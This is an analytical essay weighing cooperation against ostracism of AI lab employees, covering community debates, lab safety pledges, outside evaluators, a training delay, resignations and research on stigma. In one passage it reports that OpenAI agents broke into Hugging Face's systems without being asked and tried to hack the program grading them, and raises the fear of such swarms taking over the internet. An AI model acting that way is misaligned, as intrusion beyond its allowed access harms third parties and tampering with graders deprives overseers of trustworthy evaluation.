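In the discussion under Eevee's post in 2023, Habryka argued that people's standing among effective altruists should depend partly on their careers, because most of their effect on the world comes from their work. He knew of no career as harmful as working directly on the most advanced AGI capabilities. He did not want people who did that work to be members in good standing unless they had a very good reason or had made some other major contribution. He would still trade with them and sometimes hear their ideas, but he did not want them to benefit from the trust and institutions that come with membership.

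Habryka objected to bullying and to pressuring people by implying that everyone agreed. He wanted members to tell each other honestly when they thought a job did harm. He drew a comparison with Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism who stole from the customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Habryka thought that founding a company like OpenAI had substantially worse consequences than Bankman-Fried's fraud, but that the average capabilities researcher did less harm than Bankman-Fried. He did not want most people to treat that researcher like a fraudster, because clear lines are easier to draw around fraud.

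The commenter levin argued that criticism gives lab employees useful information, whether or not it punishes them. If nobody criticizes them, they never learn that others think their work makes the world worse or may be judging them for it. Levin thought employees acting in good faith need to know both, and that telling them is worth some awkward conversations and hurt feelings. Their answers also help the critic, since people who have thought seriously about their job can usually defend it. Levin cited FTX as a warning of what happens when people trust colleagues without questioning them about their work.

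Another participant in the thread, Søren Elverlin, had tried this at a party. An Anthropic developer who said he worked on capabilities told him the chance of doom was 50%. When Elverlin asked politely about AI safety, the developer did not seem to have thought much about it. One conversation proves very little, but it is the kind of case levin had in mind, in which a friend's question might be the first serious challenge the person has heard.

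Loss of standing can also make people less willing to speak. In "Association taxes are collusion subsidies", Grace pointed out that if people blame Alice for associating with Bob, Alice loses whenever Bob's reputation falls, so she has a reason to keep quiet about anything bad she has seen him do. Grace thought guilt by association might still be worth having overall. Employees and their friends see the most of what happens at an AI lab, and they would have more reason to protect the lab's name if their own standing depended on it. Habryka's rule avoids part of this problem because it applies to people who do the work and not to their friends.

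### Evil work and evil people

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the harshest proposal in 2025, in a LessWrong discussion about how boldly to warn of AI risk. He thought that besides sharing technical fears, people had to call those who lead, fund, defend or work in the AGI industry evil, and ostracize them. He included the labs' safety staff, whose work he regarded as safety-washing and public relations. After they had suffered intense shame and some months of despair, he argued, the community should let them earn their way back by blowing the whistle on their former employers and joining the fight against superintelligence.

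He argued partly that if safety advocates say an industry may kill everyone's children and then go to parties with the people who work in it, the public will conclude that they do not mean it. Parents who believe someone is threatening their children, he reasoned, denounce that person and rally others against them. He suspected that advocates held back because lab researchers were their friends and housemates, and clever in the same ways they were.

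One reader agreed that this was a moral and political conflict, but thought criticism should target the work rather than most of the people doing it. In this reader's view, it is fine to tell a researcher that the work is evil, or that the company has one of the worst goals ever. Telling most researchers that they are evil is a mistake, because it makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually and for the two sides to negotiate. The reader was still ready to call people evil if they had thought about human extinction and endorsed it. Another participant, who had joined protests outside the labs and supported some stigma, worried about mistakes. This participant argued that if you help cast someone out and turn out to be wrong, saying "oops" is not enough, and you owe that person something significant.

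Miller answered that AI developers and safety experts had been talking openly for a decade. He thought that mutual respect, pleas for gradual change, and well-meaning effective altruists joining the companies to nudge them toward safety had all failed. Critics should polarize people, he argued, while they still had some moral and social leverage. He added that lab staff were taking very large salaries despite knowing the risk, which in his view put them individually at fault.

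Even if Miller's history is accurate, it does not show that ostracism would do better, because nobody knows how the labs would have behaved without those ten years of conversation. He and his critics were also thinking of different audiences. Open condemnation might persuade the public that the danger is real but make researchers stop listening, as it did with at least one OpenAI employee who replied to him. His plan needs both audiences, because the whistleblowers he hopes for must come from the people he wants to shun.

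In a separate exchange, Habryka pressed Miller on whom to stigmatize. Habryka wanted serious social consequences for people responsible for building AGI, but not for everyone associated with AI, such as self-driving car engineers. Miller largely agreed, and wished there were better words to distinguish narrow, safe AI from attempts to build a superintelligence. They would probably still disagree about a lab's safety staff. Miller condemned them as a group, while Habryka had said in 2023 that he reserved his extra disapproval for those who did capabilities work and called it safety.

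## Evidence on influence, the race, trust and backlash

Both camps made predictions about how AI companies and their staff would behave, and by late 2026 they had four years of events to check those predictions against. Nearly all of this evidence is limited because the AI safety community as a whole never treated the labs as enemies, so nobody knows how the labs would have responded if it had.

### Promises, auditors and a six-week delay

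In July 2023 OpenAI made the kind of promise that advocates of cooperation hope for. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this problem over those four years. The promise didn't cover computing power secured later, though many readers thought it did. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold by 2027, the promised amount would be 2% of it.

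The team never got computing power on that scale. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". When US senators asked about the promise, OpenAI replied that the promise had always covered safety work across the company. The original announcement did say that many teams would contribute, but people in and around OpenAI had understood that the computing power was for work on superintelligence. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still technically keep its promise, though outsiders can't check whether it does.

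Few safety researchers have had better access than Sutskever and Leike, but that access did not get their team what it needed. Hostility might not have worked any better, since a company with no goodwill toward safety researchers might have promised them nothing.

Anthropic's measures in 2026 are easier to check. In September its chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

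In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work. Syzov (2026) reported in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood" with employee-level access*, that the team had six people, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes but can still require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

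METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could hardly have made that judgment without seeing private data.

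The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. For both reports, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, a much broader right than it had described in October. Access let METR learn things and disagree in public, but readers have to trust its conclusions without seeing most of the reasons for them. The arrangement does not let METR stop Anthropic from training a model.

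On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, for its next model from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the delay as a voluntary step toward the laws Amodei wanted. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that make its models more capable. Amodei said the delay could get longer if progress on safety and security was not good enough by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

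Some people doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked how anyone could rule out safety-washing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be about to use its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company was using the announcement as cover, someone inside would blow the whistle. METR's team may be able to find out.

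It is also unclear whether friendly relations contributed to any of this. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

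Neither reason is advice from a friend. Amodei still thinks a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them, so years of contact with people who wanted one had apparently not persuaded him. But his account of the swarm links to METR's investigation, and he adopted the slogan "pacing the frontier" from the letter lab employees had published in July. He seems to have changed his mind mostly because of events, and people with access helped him decide what those events meant. That is his own version, though, and chief executives have reasons to present their decisions well.

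### The same three companies in front

Alexander feared that shaming the careful companies would let careless ones take the lead. The three companies he considered the leaders in 2022 still lead in late 2026, though DeepMind has since merged into Google's wider AI effort. Facebook's parent company, Meta, still trails them.

This is what Alexander wanted, but it does not test his prediction, because nobody shamed the leaders on the scale he had in mind. They may have stayed ahead because the pressure was mild, or because of their money and talent, in which case heavier pressure would not have changed the outcome.

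Being ahead also means only that their models are more capable. Agents from OpenAI, one of the companies Alexander considered careful, attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Meanwhile, Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter. Alexander's argument depends on the leading companies being more careful than the followers. That gap looks smaller than it did in 2022, though a few incidents and signatures are a poor measure of it.

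If the careful companies kept the lead, it has been a short one. Amodei said the leading US companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Six weeks is 6% to 12% of that time. A six-week delay would cut the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point in the invented example used earlier for Alexander's argument, where each year of delay cuts it by 2 points.

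Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done. But on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than anything it had released.

Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company does well and its rivals copy it. He admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one toward good practices and one toward superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company can still set an example from second place, by Amodei's account.

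A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with rough numbers, supposing that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly and 60% of the time if a rival does. On those numbers, stopping alone looks like a bad bet, but how bad depends on how likely Anthropic is to win. If it would win half the time, the chance of a good outcome is 70% with Anthropic in the race and 60% without it. Leaving would then be better for the world only if it slowed the other labs enough to raise that 60% above 70%. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's presence helps or how much safer its departure would make its rivals, and Mowshowitz and the commenter disagree largely because they guess differently about these effects.

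### Employees who spoke

AI researchers were worried about extinction well before the events of 2026. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 repeat of the survey with 2,778 respondents. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

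Respondents to the 2023 survey broadly agreed that safety research should have higher priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, so researchers who worry about AI do not necessarily support slowing it down. These surveys covered people who publish at the main AI conferences, many of whom work at universities, and had no question about who or what had worried the respondents.

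The July letter is more relevant to the cooperative position because lab employees signed it. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that it had nearly 1,400 signatures by September. In 2025, the Google DeepMind safety researcher who declined to call for a ban on AGI had said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees called for one. The letter asked for much less than a ban, so he may still be right, but far more employees signed a public warning than his estimate might have led people to expect.

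Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on social media when explaining his decision. He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake for civilization. He said that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible.

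Two colleagues who had stayed confirmed parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. (CNN reported his estimate as under 10%, but Nolan quotes the post.) He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He later clarified that, according to Anthropic's risk report, current systems had little chance of gaining that kind of power.

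Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic. He wrote that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones, and that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors lead the companies to carry on anyway.

An advocate of cooperation can point out that Hubinger and Marks were senior enough to make people listen. If their friends had talked them out of working at a lab, or had shunned them until they stopped caring what safety people thought, perhaps nobody at Anthropic would have backed Coxon up. An advocate of leaving can answer that two senior employees already held these views, but the views made the news only after a junior colleague resigned.

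The order of events supports both. Gold and colleagues say that Coxon's thread gained attention after Hubinger endorsed it. Coxon's resignation would probably have been easier to dismiss if no one inside had confirmed it, and Hubinger might not have posted that day if Coxon had kept his job. In the remarks the press quoted, none of the three credited kind or unkind treatment by outsiders. They talked about the race and the state of alignment research, and Marks also mentioned the recent hacks.

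David Robinson's departure from OpenAI better fits the case for leaving. He had spent three and a half years there and had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October he wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's practice of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". He thought those failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures.

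Robinson had the kind of job in which a worried employee is supposed to be able to make a company behave more responsibly, and he concluded that the culture was broken. His experience is a reason to doubt that insiders can change a lab. But he knew enough to make that case because he had done the job, which supports having some worried people work at labs for a few years.

Company heads had begun to talk about slowing down too. In July, after the first testing incidents, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Anthropic agreed publicly in September, two days after Coxon resigned, and asked for a lawful and verifiable way for companies to slow down together. Amodei still rejects a full pause. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", 11 days after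 Anthropic's record stock market listing raised $81 billion. Lab staff and their bosses were clearly open to influence by 2026, but incidents, letters, resignations and private persuasion came within a few months of each other, so nobody can separate their effects.

### Reactions to stigma

The most direct evidence that stigma backfires is one person's account. In the 2025 discussion where Miller proposed ostracizing lab employees, an alignment researcher at OpenAI wrote that he was one of the people the tactic was supposed to deter, and that he doubted it would work. By then other participants were arguing about whether Adolf Eichmann, who helped organize the Holocaust, had been evil or just a careerist, and one thought many lab employees viewed their careers the same way. The researcher, much of whose extended family had died in the Holocaust, called the comparisons abhorrent and said the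 thread did not motivate him to engage with people who held such positions.

He also said he took the risk from AI very seriously and was open to talking with people who disagreed with him. He drew the line at Nazi comparisons, so his reaction is weak evidence of how he would take a friend's mild disapproval. It does show a problem with ostracism, which is that people hardly mind losing the company of someone they already want to avoid. Another participant replied that if the risk is as large as many believe, lab staff should expect people to consider whether their work is extremely harmful, and should not treat the question as insane.

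*The Activist's Dilemma* (Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, 2020) reports six psychology experiments on how extreme protests affect public support. Participants learned about protests by movements such as animal rights and opposition to abortion. Some protests were moderate, and others were extreme, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property. In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its protests were extreme, and in five they also supported its cause less. They identified less with the extreme protesters and thought those protesters had behaved immorally.

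*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two online experiments, on animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied the description of a more radical group in the same movement. When the radicals used tactics such as property destruction, the moderates seemed more reasonable and gained support. Radical goals alone did not have this effect.

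The two findings are compatible, because the first is about support for people who use harsh tactics and the second is about support for their moderate allies. Miller's approach might make Miller unpopular and Grace more persuasive. But both papers measure public opinion, not the reactions of the workers whom activists target, and refusing to invite someone to dinner is much milder than vandalism. A lab employee who feels insulted may also blame the whole AI safety community, including the moderates.

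Protest against the labs stayed small in early 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd outside Anthropic's office in March at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, an activist group that condemned the attack. Transformer argued that if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalized people, one might expect decades of climate activism to have led to more violence against oil executives than they had. More than a thousand lab employees signed their letter in July, so public hostility had not frightened all of them into silence, though more might have signed in a calmer year.

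Stigma could also work by making it harder for labs to hire. Using Swiss labor-market data and a laboratory experiment, Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber (2020) found in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* that work people consider immoral pays more, and that those who mind immoral acts least are more likely to take it. If AI labs follow this pattern, stigma would raise their wage bills and leave them with less scrupulous staff, so both supporters and opponents of stigma could cite the result. The study did not cover AI researchers or show how far disapproval would slow a company that can pay almost any salary.

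Amodei's account of recruiting suggests that companies notice why candidates turn them down. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates name a practice only to show Anthropic that they fit in, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits want. Even if Amodei is right, the pressure works because the rejected company can copy the practice to win the next recruit, and someone who refuses to work at any AI lab gives it no practice to copy.
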